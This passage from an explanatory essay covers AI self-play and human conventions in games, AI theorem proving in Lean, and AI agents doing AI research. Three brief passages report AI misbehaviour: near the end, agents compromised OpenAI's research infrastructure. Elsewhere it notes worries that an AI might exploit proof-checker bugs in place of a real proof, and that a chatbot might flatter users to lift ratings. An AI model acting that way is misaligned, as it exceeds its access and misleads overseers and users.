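A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus, a program trained by self-play with this penalty built in. Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of λ values, so some play much like typical people and others play more ruthlessly. It uses a very small λ for its own moves, because it needs to respond well to people but doesn't have to play like them. In the north-south game, once some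 of the simulated partners habitually go south, going south brings a higher reward, so the program learns to do it through ordinary reward-seeking.

They held a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Every game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. Each of four programs played 50 games:

| Program | Training | Average score | Elo rank among the 43 who played at least 5 games |
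|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27 percent | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26 percent | 3 |
| BRBot | Learns the best reply to imitated human play | 23 percent | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13 percent | 32 |

These averages have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points, so they don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

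Starting from human data is not enough if training can then move away from it. In a separate test against a mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent. A program that began with human-trained networks and then improved by unrestricted self-play drifted away from human habits during training and scored only 15 percent, little better than DORA's 13.

Human games may also have helped by providing examples of good moves that self-play would take a long time to discover. But DORA didn't need this help in two-player Diplomacy, where the number of possible orders is also enormous, so incompatible habits probably matter more.

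The problem is obvious in full Diplomacy, where players negotiate in natural language. A program that developed its own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. Language models have already learned English from human text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that even a fairly small model with 24 billion weights could reliably complete full games without special training, though larger models played better.

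### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Private habits cause even more trouble in fully cooperative games. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they must play the cards in order using a limited supply of hints. Ataraxos's methods also work here, and two copies of the program average 24.65 out of a possible 25. People averaged 23.37 in a set of 1,858 two-player games from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025).

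The copies get such scores partly by giving hints extra meanings. A hint that literally points out a red card could also mean "play your oldest card" if both players use the same code. Programs from separate training runs usually don't use that code, and neither do people. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore describe play with unfamiliar partners as unsolved, even though self-play scores in Hanabi are nearly perfect. To test such play cheaply, they trained stand-ins for human players on more than 147,000 games between people.

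Strangers can sometimes find a common choice from the rules alone. Suppose the two allies in the north-south game can also stay put, which earns each 0.8 if both do it. North and south are interchangeable, so an ally who picks either can expect to match a stranger only half the time, for an average of 0.5. If both allies reason this way, they stay put and each get 0.8. Other-Play, a training method from 2020, uses symmetries like this one to discourage arbitrary codes. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), Hanabi programs trained with Other-Play scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-play programs did. But designers have to specify the symmetries in advance, and many games have no neutral choice like staying put.

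Until recently even the best methods did poorly in Overcooked V2, in which two cooks have to prepare dishes together. In Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, language models did much better by writing programs to play the game. The models could test a program only by letting it play with itself, but they had instructions to make it work with strangers. Each pair of numbers below gives the average score with a partner from the same run and then with one from a separate run of the same method:

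| Method | Simple cooking layout | Layout where partners must agree on a code during play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 172, then 36 | 145, then −81 |
| Other-Play | 149, then 47 | 121, then −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198, then 191 | 161, then 155 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 198, then 197 | 172, then 168 |

The programs written by language models lost almost nothing when paired with unfamiliar partners, and programs by models from different companies also worked together. In the second layout, the programs could settle on a code while they played, so they did not need to start with the right one. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain these results, because GPT-6 Astra got none right when asked to name the six standard layouts.

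These results depend on more than the rules. The models had learned from a vast amount of human text, and this shared background may lead them to the same obvious choices. In Hanabi, where the codes are more arbitrary, Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use. The resulting programs played better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier methods did. The strongest results came from self-play training that stayed close to the moves of a program written by a language model.

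Bots are only a substitute for human partners, and people care about more than the score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that the score a person and a bot reached together in Hanabi was a weak predictor of how much the person liked the bot as a teammate. The bot's scores with other bots were weak to moderate predictors.

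## Proving theorems from formal axioms

Whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms does not depend on anyone's habits, so mathematics has no equivalent of the private conventions that hurt DORA in Diplomacy. The axiom-ceiling argument also applies most literally in mathematics, because a mathematician's starting material includes an actual list of axioms, and the deductive closure of those axioms contained every theorem before anyone proved it.

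### Lean in the place of the rules

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and skip steps that other experts can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a *formal proof* includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that doing this usually takes a computer. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean, the program most popular with mathematicians for this work, which is both a programming language and a *proof assistant*. Lean has a large library of proved results called Mathlib, almost all of which rests on Lean's built-in logic and three further axioms.

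A user builds a proof by applying *tactics*, small programs that each carry out a piece of reasoning and update the list of goals still open. Take Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, in the form "for every whole number n, some prime is greater than n". Here n! means 1 × 2 × … × n:

| Tactic, in words | Goals still open |
|---|---|
| (start) | For every n, some prime is greater than n |
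| Let n be any whole number | Some prime is greater than n |
| Let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 above 1 | p is prime; p is greater than n |
| Use the library's theorem that such a factor is always prime | p is greater than n |
| Suppose p is at most n. Then p divides both n! and n! + 1, so it divides 1, which is impossible | None |

If n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5.

The list of open goals corresponds to a position in a board game, a tactic to a move and an empty list to a win. Once the list is empty, a small trusted program called the *kernel* checks the complete proof and accepts or rejects it as a whole. A single gap means rejection, though the user can still use any intermediate result they have fully proved.

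The kernel checks a proof only against the statement that someone typed in, which may not be the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way of writing this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as meaningful, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

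### How proving differs from playing Go

| | Go | Proving in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Length | AlphaZero's training games stopped at 722 moves | No limit |
| Choices at each step | At most 361 points and a pass | Any valid tactic, including new definitions and intermediate statements |
| Opponent | A copy of the program, always about equally strong | None |
| Result | Every finished game has one | There may be neither a proof nor a disproof |

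The table understates the difference in length. Backward induction would eventually solve Go, and anyone can calculate in advance a limit on how long that would take. No such limit can be calculated for finding proofs. If a formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof for every theorem of a certain length, a program could find out whether any statement is provable by checking all proofs up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement, so there is no such formula. Some short theorems therefore have extremely long shortest proofs, and the closeness claim fails even more thoroughly here than it does for chess on ever larger boards.

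Provers also have to choose their own intermediate statements. A Go player picks each move from at most a few hundred legal ones, but a prover may have to invent something the theorem doesn't mention, such as the number n! + 1 in a proof of Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

Without an opponent, a program also has trouble finding problems of the right difficulty. An untrained program that starts on hard problems will fail to prove nearly all of them, and running out of time doesn't show whether the statement was false, the proof was long or the search was poor.

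### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to Lean. The program, AlphaProof, has a network of 3 billion weights that takes the open goals as input and returns a policy and a value. The policy is a list of promising tactics, written as text. The value estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and uses the values to decide where to search further.

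Unlike AlphaZero's search tree, AlphaProof's has to handle tactics that split a goal into several subgoals. The program must prove every subgoal, but it needs only one successful tactic for each. The proof that checkers is a draw has the same structure. AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic it applies, which favours short proofs. If a goal splits into subgoals that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the program scores the split position as −7, based on the longer branch, rather than −10, based on both.

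Training had four stages:

1. The network learned to predict the next piece of text in about 300 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib.
3. A separate language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from its successes. Training of this kind, in which a program learns from the rewards its own attempts earn, is *reinforcement learning*.

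The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, would be a usable exercise with a very short disproof.

The fourth stage took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's chips for 20 days. By the end, the program had settled all but a fraction of the 80 million statements and had become much better at problems it had not trained on. With only 300 simulations, it solved about 30 percent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. More training had reduced the amount of search needed, as Jones had found in Hex.

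For the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes back into training on a single problem, which AlphaZero never did. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations. If the problem asks for all functions with some property, for example, one variant might ask only about straight-line functions, and another only for the function's value at zero. AlphaProof runs its learning loop on the variants and the original until it proves the original or runs out of time. The easier variants give it problems it can solve, which partly makes up for the lack of an opponent.

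Hubert and colleagues compared training on variants of each problem with searching for longer. Increasing the search from 2 chip-minutes to 12 chip-hours per problem raised the share solved by over 10 percentage points, both on the Olympiad problems and on a set of university-level problems. Training on variants added another 15 points on both sets but used hundreds of chip-days per problem.

At the Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score and the first medal-level result by an AI system (Google DeepMind, 2024). Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The computation took days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

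Newer programs have surpassed that score. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad and two that solved all 12 problems of that year's Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for American undergraduates.

### Old conjectures settled in autumn 2026

Contest problems have known solutions, so a program that solves them is catching up with people. By October 2026 seven Lean experts, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, were calling AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", and it had begun to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades:

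| Question | Open since | Answer from AI | In Lean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are five colours enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always differ? | 1950 | No, September 2026 | Yes |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | Proved 18 October 2026, published 26 October | Yes, on 19 October |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved, published 20 November 2026 | Yes, and at first only there |
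| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | 1957, in its original form | Disproved, published 24 November 2026 | Yes |

The colouring problem shows most clearly how a new idea can replace search. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours with an arrangement of 1,581 points, which others later cut to 509. OpenAI's model ruled out five colours without finding an arrangement that needs six. It proved that any valid five-colouring of the plane would lead to another of an especially well-behaved kind, and then that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed that the model had searched cleverly for a larger arrangement. An exhaustive search would have found one eventually, because according to a 1951 theorem of Nicolaas de Bruijn and Paul Erdős, some finite arrangement of points must need six colours.

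A wave can focus very sharply for an instant. Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture is that the focusing is always much weaker at a typical moment. Mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof, and *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that it covers every dimension and depends on a newly constructed differential equation. Two other famous conjectures follow from it, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which mathematicians settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

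OpenAI's announcement also included a disproof of the *exponential time hypothesis*, again with a Lean version. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to determine whether a logical formula can be made true grows exponentially with the number of its variables. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that particular problems are hard. So the time a search needs also follows from the axioms, and experts had been overestimating it in this case. According to 杨, turning the result into practical algorithms will take much more work.

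The Hirsch conjecture is about *polyhedra*, solids with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps along the edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other on a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it needed only about 5 percent more steps than the conjecture allows. That left open the polynomial version, which allows any number of steps up to some fixed polynomial in n and d. This version matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems that in its textbook form moves from corner to corner.

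OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Kalai had led an open online collaboration to prove or disprove in 2010 (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that some researchers expected it to be true and others false, and that most would not have bet either way. Huiberts had not read the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate, and adds, citing an AI, that the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Nobody could have found it by trying examples, since even a list of one corner's coordinates would not fit in the observable universe. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which Kalai's second collaboration had worked on in 2015.

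The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis puts all the zeros except some trivial ones on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard estimate of this number is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

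Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools matched its theorem to the statement already in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

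Such care was necessary. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models had helped expose a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an AI do this without being asked, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the volunteers used it. When a paper is labelled "checked in Lean", less may also have been checked than the label suggests. Xena looked at 722 papers that OpenAI had released in October. About 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not even state the paper's main theorem.

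In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, during which Claude improved a long-standing result on how many of the zeros are known to lie on the critical line. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that, a week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected one around 2035. The axioms were the same in August and November, and in essence they date from the 1920s, which shows that a consequence of known axioms can take a century to prove.

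### How much the models owed to human mathematics

Unlike AlphaZero, which began with random moves, none of these provers started from scratch. Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and to imitate expert proofs, and people had written the million problems from which its exercises were made. The models of 2026 had been trained on far more material.

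Their proofs often build directly on earlier work. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. The proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets further with techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields probably knew collectively. A month earlier, he had made little progress on the problem with an older model, GPT-5.5. The argument for the Riemann hypothesis derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1970 for a related problem, and Alpöge chose the analogy that Claude then pursued. By contrast, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits OpenAI's system with the arguments for the company's August results and says that staff helped write them up and formalise them.

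A defender of the axiom-ceiling argument can therefore object, correctly, that these programs did not work alone, which makes mathematics a weaker test than Go of what a program can find without people. But closeness also explains these results poorly. The mathematicians who failed to prove these theorems had the same axioms and much of the same literature. That literature consists largely of consequences that people had already worked out, so it mostly gave the models a head start on the search. It also gave them information that axioms cannot provide about which questions are worth asking, and every conjecture in the table came from a person.

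Programs can take over some of the question-setting. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu and colleagues trained a language model on programming puzzles that it made up for itself. Some puzzles give a program and an input and ask for the output, some give the output and ask for an input, and some give examples and ask for the program. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so the computer language does the job that Lean does for proofs. The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and also for setting them, and the second reward depends on how often its own attempts succeed:

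| Successful attempts out of 8 | Reward for setting the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

Hard but solvable puzzles earn the highest reward, so the difficulty rises as the model improves, as an opponent's strength does in self-play. A model with 7 billion weights gained about 10 points on average across standard tests of coding and mathematics, starting from one trivial program that returns its input and without being given any puzzles. Larger models gained more.

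But the name is an exaggeration. Zhao and colleagues started from models that had already learned from trillions of words of human text and code, and the extra training may mainly have taught them to use this knowledge more reliably. Unlike AlphaProof, their method didn't need human exercises, but it still depended on human text.

The closest thing to AlphaZero in mathematics is a much more modest system described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Gabriel Poesia and colleagues gave a network with random weights only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or elementary logic. It invented conjectures, tried to prove them and learned from both, and over time its conjectures became harder and its proofs better. The theorems it proved were elementary and already well known. So a program can improve at mathematics from axioms alone, but research-level results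 have so far come only from systems that learned from people first.

### Where the axioms really do run out

A famous theorem supports the axiom-ceiling argument. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a program to list, then some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Such statements are called *independent* of the axioms.

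A short argument about computer programs shows why. Assume that the axioms prove nothing false about programs, and suppose they could settle, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Anyone could then find out whether a given program stops by listing all possible proofs until one gives the answer. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so some programs must run forever even though the axioms cannot prove that they do.

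Neither a faster computer nor a better search can overcome this limit. The best-known case is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither disprove it nor prove it. A prover working from those axioms would search forever for a proof or disproof.

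A statement that a set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove can be settled by adopting another axiom. Goodstein's theorem, about sequences of numbers that grow enormously before they fall to zero, is independent of the usual axioms of arithmetic but has a short proof in set theory. A program could add axioms as well, but it could not derive the truth of a new axiom from the old ones. Like human mathematicians, it would need some other reason to trust the new axiom.

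Independence is seldom the obstacle in ordinary mathematics. Most known examples concern very general infinite sets or come from logicians who were looking for independent statements. Before November 2026, no one knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was independent, but like the other questions in the table, it turned out to have an answer. This record slightly understates how often independence is the obstacle, because an independent statement looks like a hard open problem until someone proves it independent.

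Turing machines, minimal theoretical computers that follow a numbered set of instructions called states, give a rough idea of how complex a question must be before the axioms cannot settle it. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed one with 7,910 states whose behaviour standard set theory cannot settle, and others have since built one with fewer than 1,000. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which five-state machines ever stop, and checked the result in Coq, another proof assistant. The five-state problem took decades of effort even though each machine's instructions fit on an index card, and none of the delay was due to independence.

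## From a better player to a better learner

AlphaZero's network changed at every training step, but the training loop, search formula and loss stayed as its programmers had written them. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is ordinary self-improvement, not the recursive kind. The axiom-ceiling argument also covers programs that get better at improving themselves, and skill at Go doesn't help a program do that. AlphaZero's network has no output that could propose a better network design or loss, so even if it played perfectly, it couldn't design a Go program. The changes that greatly reduced the compute needed to train KataGo came from its programmer, Wu.

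AlphaZero's training contains some feedback, since the network and the search improve each other. But in Jones's Hex experiments, each further gain of 500 points still required ten times as much computation.

A program that improved its own way of learning might speed up or slow down. Suppose it needs 100 days to find a change that makes it twice as fast at finding further changes. If the next such change is equally hard to find, it takes 50 days, the one after that takes 25, and the total never exceeds 200 days. If each change is twice as hard to find as the last, every one takes 100 days and progress is steady. If each is three times as hard, they take 100, 150 and 225 days. The pace therefore depends on how quickly the changes get harder to find, whether or not they already follow from the program's starting material.

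### Three reactions to AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether one AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero needed very little of either, and Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side. The program had "entirely discarded" centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. In about two years, computer Go had gone from being no real challenge for professionals to being clearly better than them, and he took this to show that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

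Yudkowsky conceded that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play". He expected his opponents to fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He wanted that claim written down so that people could watch for evidence against it. Defenders of the axiom-ceiling argument make a similar claim when they deny coverage.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system's abilities could grow across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. In his experience, most software solves problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, and he expected that "simple general tools just won't be enough" for an AI with broad abilities. He had estimated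 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

Yudkowsky was right that simple methods could achieve a lot. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi within two months. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of Yudkowsky's post also fits the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a standard network design and a great deal of computation beat many specialised programs. But those models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their success does not show that accumulated human knowledge is unimportant. DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last, since outsiders reproduced the method and Wu then improved on it.

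Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero showed little about general ability, since its network plays only one game. His doubts about simple tools have held up less well, since language models use one basic design for translation, programming and mathematics. An estimate of centuries also looks far too slow now. He has so far been closer to the truth on his main question, because no single system has outgrown the rest of the world, and several companies have general models of similar strength.

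The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy" in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017). (*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.) AlphaGo Zero's network learns from the results of its own searches, and Christiano proposed training a question-answering system in the same way. A weak system would break a hard question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers. It would then learn to give the combined answer in one step, which would make it better at answering the parts of harder questions.

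As fig pointed out in *fig's shortform*, Christiano mistakenly wrote that AlphaGo Zero's search plays games out to see who wins. The search relies on the network's value estimates instead, and the program uses the result of the finished game later, to train the network.

That final result is also where the comparison is weakest. One reader of Christiano's post noted that somebody wins every game of Go, even if both sides play badly, whereas a chain of answers to questions may never meet an independent check. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in its description of amplification. AlphaGo Zero's method strengthens an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one by starting with small tasks and asking people to break larger ones into pieces the system can already do. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, added that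 measuring a Go program on a single scale hides the difference between capability and alignment.

Christiano's general pattern has since been useful in AlphaProof, which learns from the proofs its searches find. But AlphaProof uses Lean to check its proofs, so its success doesn't show whether the pattern works without an exact check or whether it preserves a system's aims, the two questions that mattered most to Christiano.

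### How DiscoRL learned a learning rule

None of the three claimed that AlphaGo Zero had improved its own method of learning. DeepMind's DiscoRL, described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), came closer to that eight years later. A 2020 predecessor, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already learned a complete rule for updating a network from experience, but it trained on simple tasks such as grid worlds, while DiscoRL trained on much harder games.

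In AlphaZero, people decided what the network should learn to predict and how each result should change its weights. In DiscoRL a second network, the *meta-network*, makes those decisions:

1. Give the meta-network random weights, so that it starts as a random learning rule.
2. Start a large number of game-playing programs, or *agents*, each in its own game. An agent outputs a policy and several predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning.
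3. *Inner loop.* The meta-network reads a short stretch of an agent's play, including its outputs and rewards, and returns targets for its policy and predictions. The agent's weights then move towards these targets.
4. *Outer loop.* After several such updates, estimate how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' scores, and adjust it in the direction that raises them.
5. Go back to step 3 with the adjusted meta-network, replacing old agents with new ones from time to time.

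If θ stands for an agent's weights, η for the meta-network's weights and J for the agent's average score, the outer loop follows

∇_η J = (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)

The first factor is how much a change to the meta-network changes the agent, and the second is how much that change affects the agent's score. Suppose raising one meta-network weight by 0.01 would have raised one agent weight by 0.02, which would have added 6 points to the agent's score. The outer loop then raises that meta-network weight. It adjusts all the meta-network weights this way at once, averaging over many agents.

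Oh and colleagues produced two rules, named after the number of games and tasks they learned from. The results here follow *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from | 57 Atari games | The same games, plus ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (30 three-dimensional tasks) |
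| Agents in training | 128 | 206 |
| Computation | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86, ahead of published hand-designed rules | About the same |
| ProcGen | Ahead of published methods, without having seen it | Better still, but after learning from it |
| Crafter, a survival game (unseen) | Competitive | Human level |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (unseen) | Below Disco103 | Close to MuZero |

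The Atari figure is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is the human testers' average. Disco57 also took less real time than MuZero to reach its results. But it was trained on those Atari games, so its performance in other games is better evidence of a good learning rule. In each new game, an agent started from scratch and learned by the discovered rule. In the dungeon game NetHack, which neither rule was trained on, Disco57 reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without any hand-made subtasks.

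The rule also did more than rediscover familiar methods. Some of the predictions without assigned meanings rose shortly before large rewards, and some indicated how undecided the agent would be later. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions captured information that the usual value estimates leave out.

In an independent test with less training, *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a DeepMind algorithm from 2015, using small networks and 4 million steps per game. DQN did better on average in four of six games. In a simulated moon landing, for example, DQN scored 188 and Disco103 scored 94, but in the Atari game *Qbert*, Disco103 scored 874 and DQN scored 409. The comparison doesn't overturn the original results, because it used only five agents per game and the conditions were very different from the ones Disco103 had learned under. It does show that the better learning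 rule depends on the game and the amount of training.

Gaspard also tested whether the games used for discovery have to be designed by people. A new meta-network learned from sixteen games whose rules were random neural networks. It trained agents better than an untrained meta-network on all 26 games in the study, including the six designed by people. DQN still did better on most of them, and discovery was run only once. Random games can therefore improve a learning rule, but nobody has shown that they can produce a competitive one.

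### What stayed fixed in DiscoRL

DiscoRL improved a learner, but it did not repeatedly improve itself. After the discovery run, the rule did not change while new agents used it. The outer loop that found the rule was an ordinary hand-written method and worked no better at the end than at the beginning. People also chose the games, the scores, the agents' design and the general form of the updates.

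Joel Lehman, a researcher who has worked on similar methods, thought the last of these especially important. Lehman (2025) wrote in a *Nature* commentary that the main advance was a new way for a meta-network to represent learning rules. The set of possible rules had to be large enough to include new ideas but small and smooth enough to search. People defined that set, and a radically different approach to learning would lie outside it. DiscoRL also searches the set in small steps that each have to raise scores, and Lehman doubted that such steps could lead to unlimited innovation. He did not think the work meant that AI was about to improve itself without human guidance.

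These limits come from DiscoRL's design. The agents in Lu's model can rewrite any part of themselves, so not every such system needs a top level that people wrote and the program cannot change.

### The cost of scoring a learning algorithm

Lehman considered language models that write code a promising alternative, because they can make larger changes and explore ideas more like a research community. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tried this with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A language model rewrote up to five parts of each algorithm's code, and the system kept versions that trained better agents. The chosen versions beat the originals in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains between 32 and 84 percent. Much of the improvement came from weak starting points. When the search began with stronger, publicly available code for nine of the tasks,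 the median gain was only 2.6 percent.

A poor starting point could also hold a search back. For a simulated four-legged robot, the first search improved the score by 1.4 percent and left three of the five parts of the original code unchanged. A second search from better code gained 27.3 percent, so the first had stopped well short of the best available algorithm.

Scoring these programs takes far more computing time than scoring a game of Go, because the system has to train agents from scratch with each learning algorithm it tests. Li and colleagues estimated that full tests of 230 candidates would take about 1,330 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly six hours each. At that rate, one processor would need more than 3,000 years to test as many candidates as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. Short preliminary tests cut the time for each search to about 87 hours, but they may discard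 algorithms that start slowly.

The scores are also unreliable. In one simulated task, where a robot arm must pick up and move an object, the same program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random numbers. Li and colleagues report the average, 965, as a 141-fold improvement over the original algorithm's average of 6.8. But two of the three runs scored below 6.8, so the improvement depends entirely on one run. More runs would give a better estimate but use more computation.

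Choosing what to score is harder still. Lehman pointed out that reinforcement learning assumes a reward, and nobody has a reliable way to design one for complex real-world tasks. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may improve its score by flattering them instead of giving accurate answers. A researcher choosing a question has the same problem, because it may take years to find out whether the question was worth asking. Lean can check a proof exactly, but that check doesn't measure whether the theorem was worth proving.

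### AI agents in AI research

AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79 percent success rate for checking on training runs, but a 75 percent failure rate for complex code that runs finished models. Such code can be run and timed, so an exact score evidently isn't enough to make a task easy. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spent up to 23,000 dollars a day on coding agents. Longer tasks also needed more supervision. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road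 to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security) cites an earlier OpenAI report, covering January to July, in which people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The agents caused delays of their own. On 20 July OpenAI found that they had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

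If agents can complete 46 percent of research tasks, how much they speed up research depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks, agents do 46 percent of them instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then finishes about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). If half the project's original time was spent waiting for experiments to run, the figure falls to about 1.3. Checking the agents' work would lower it further, though agents can also start experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

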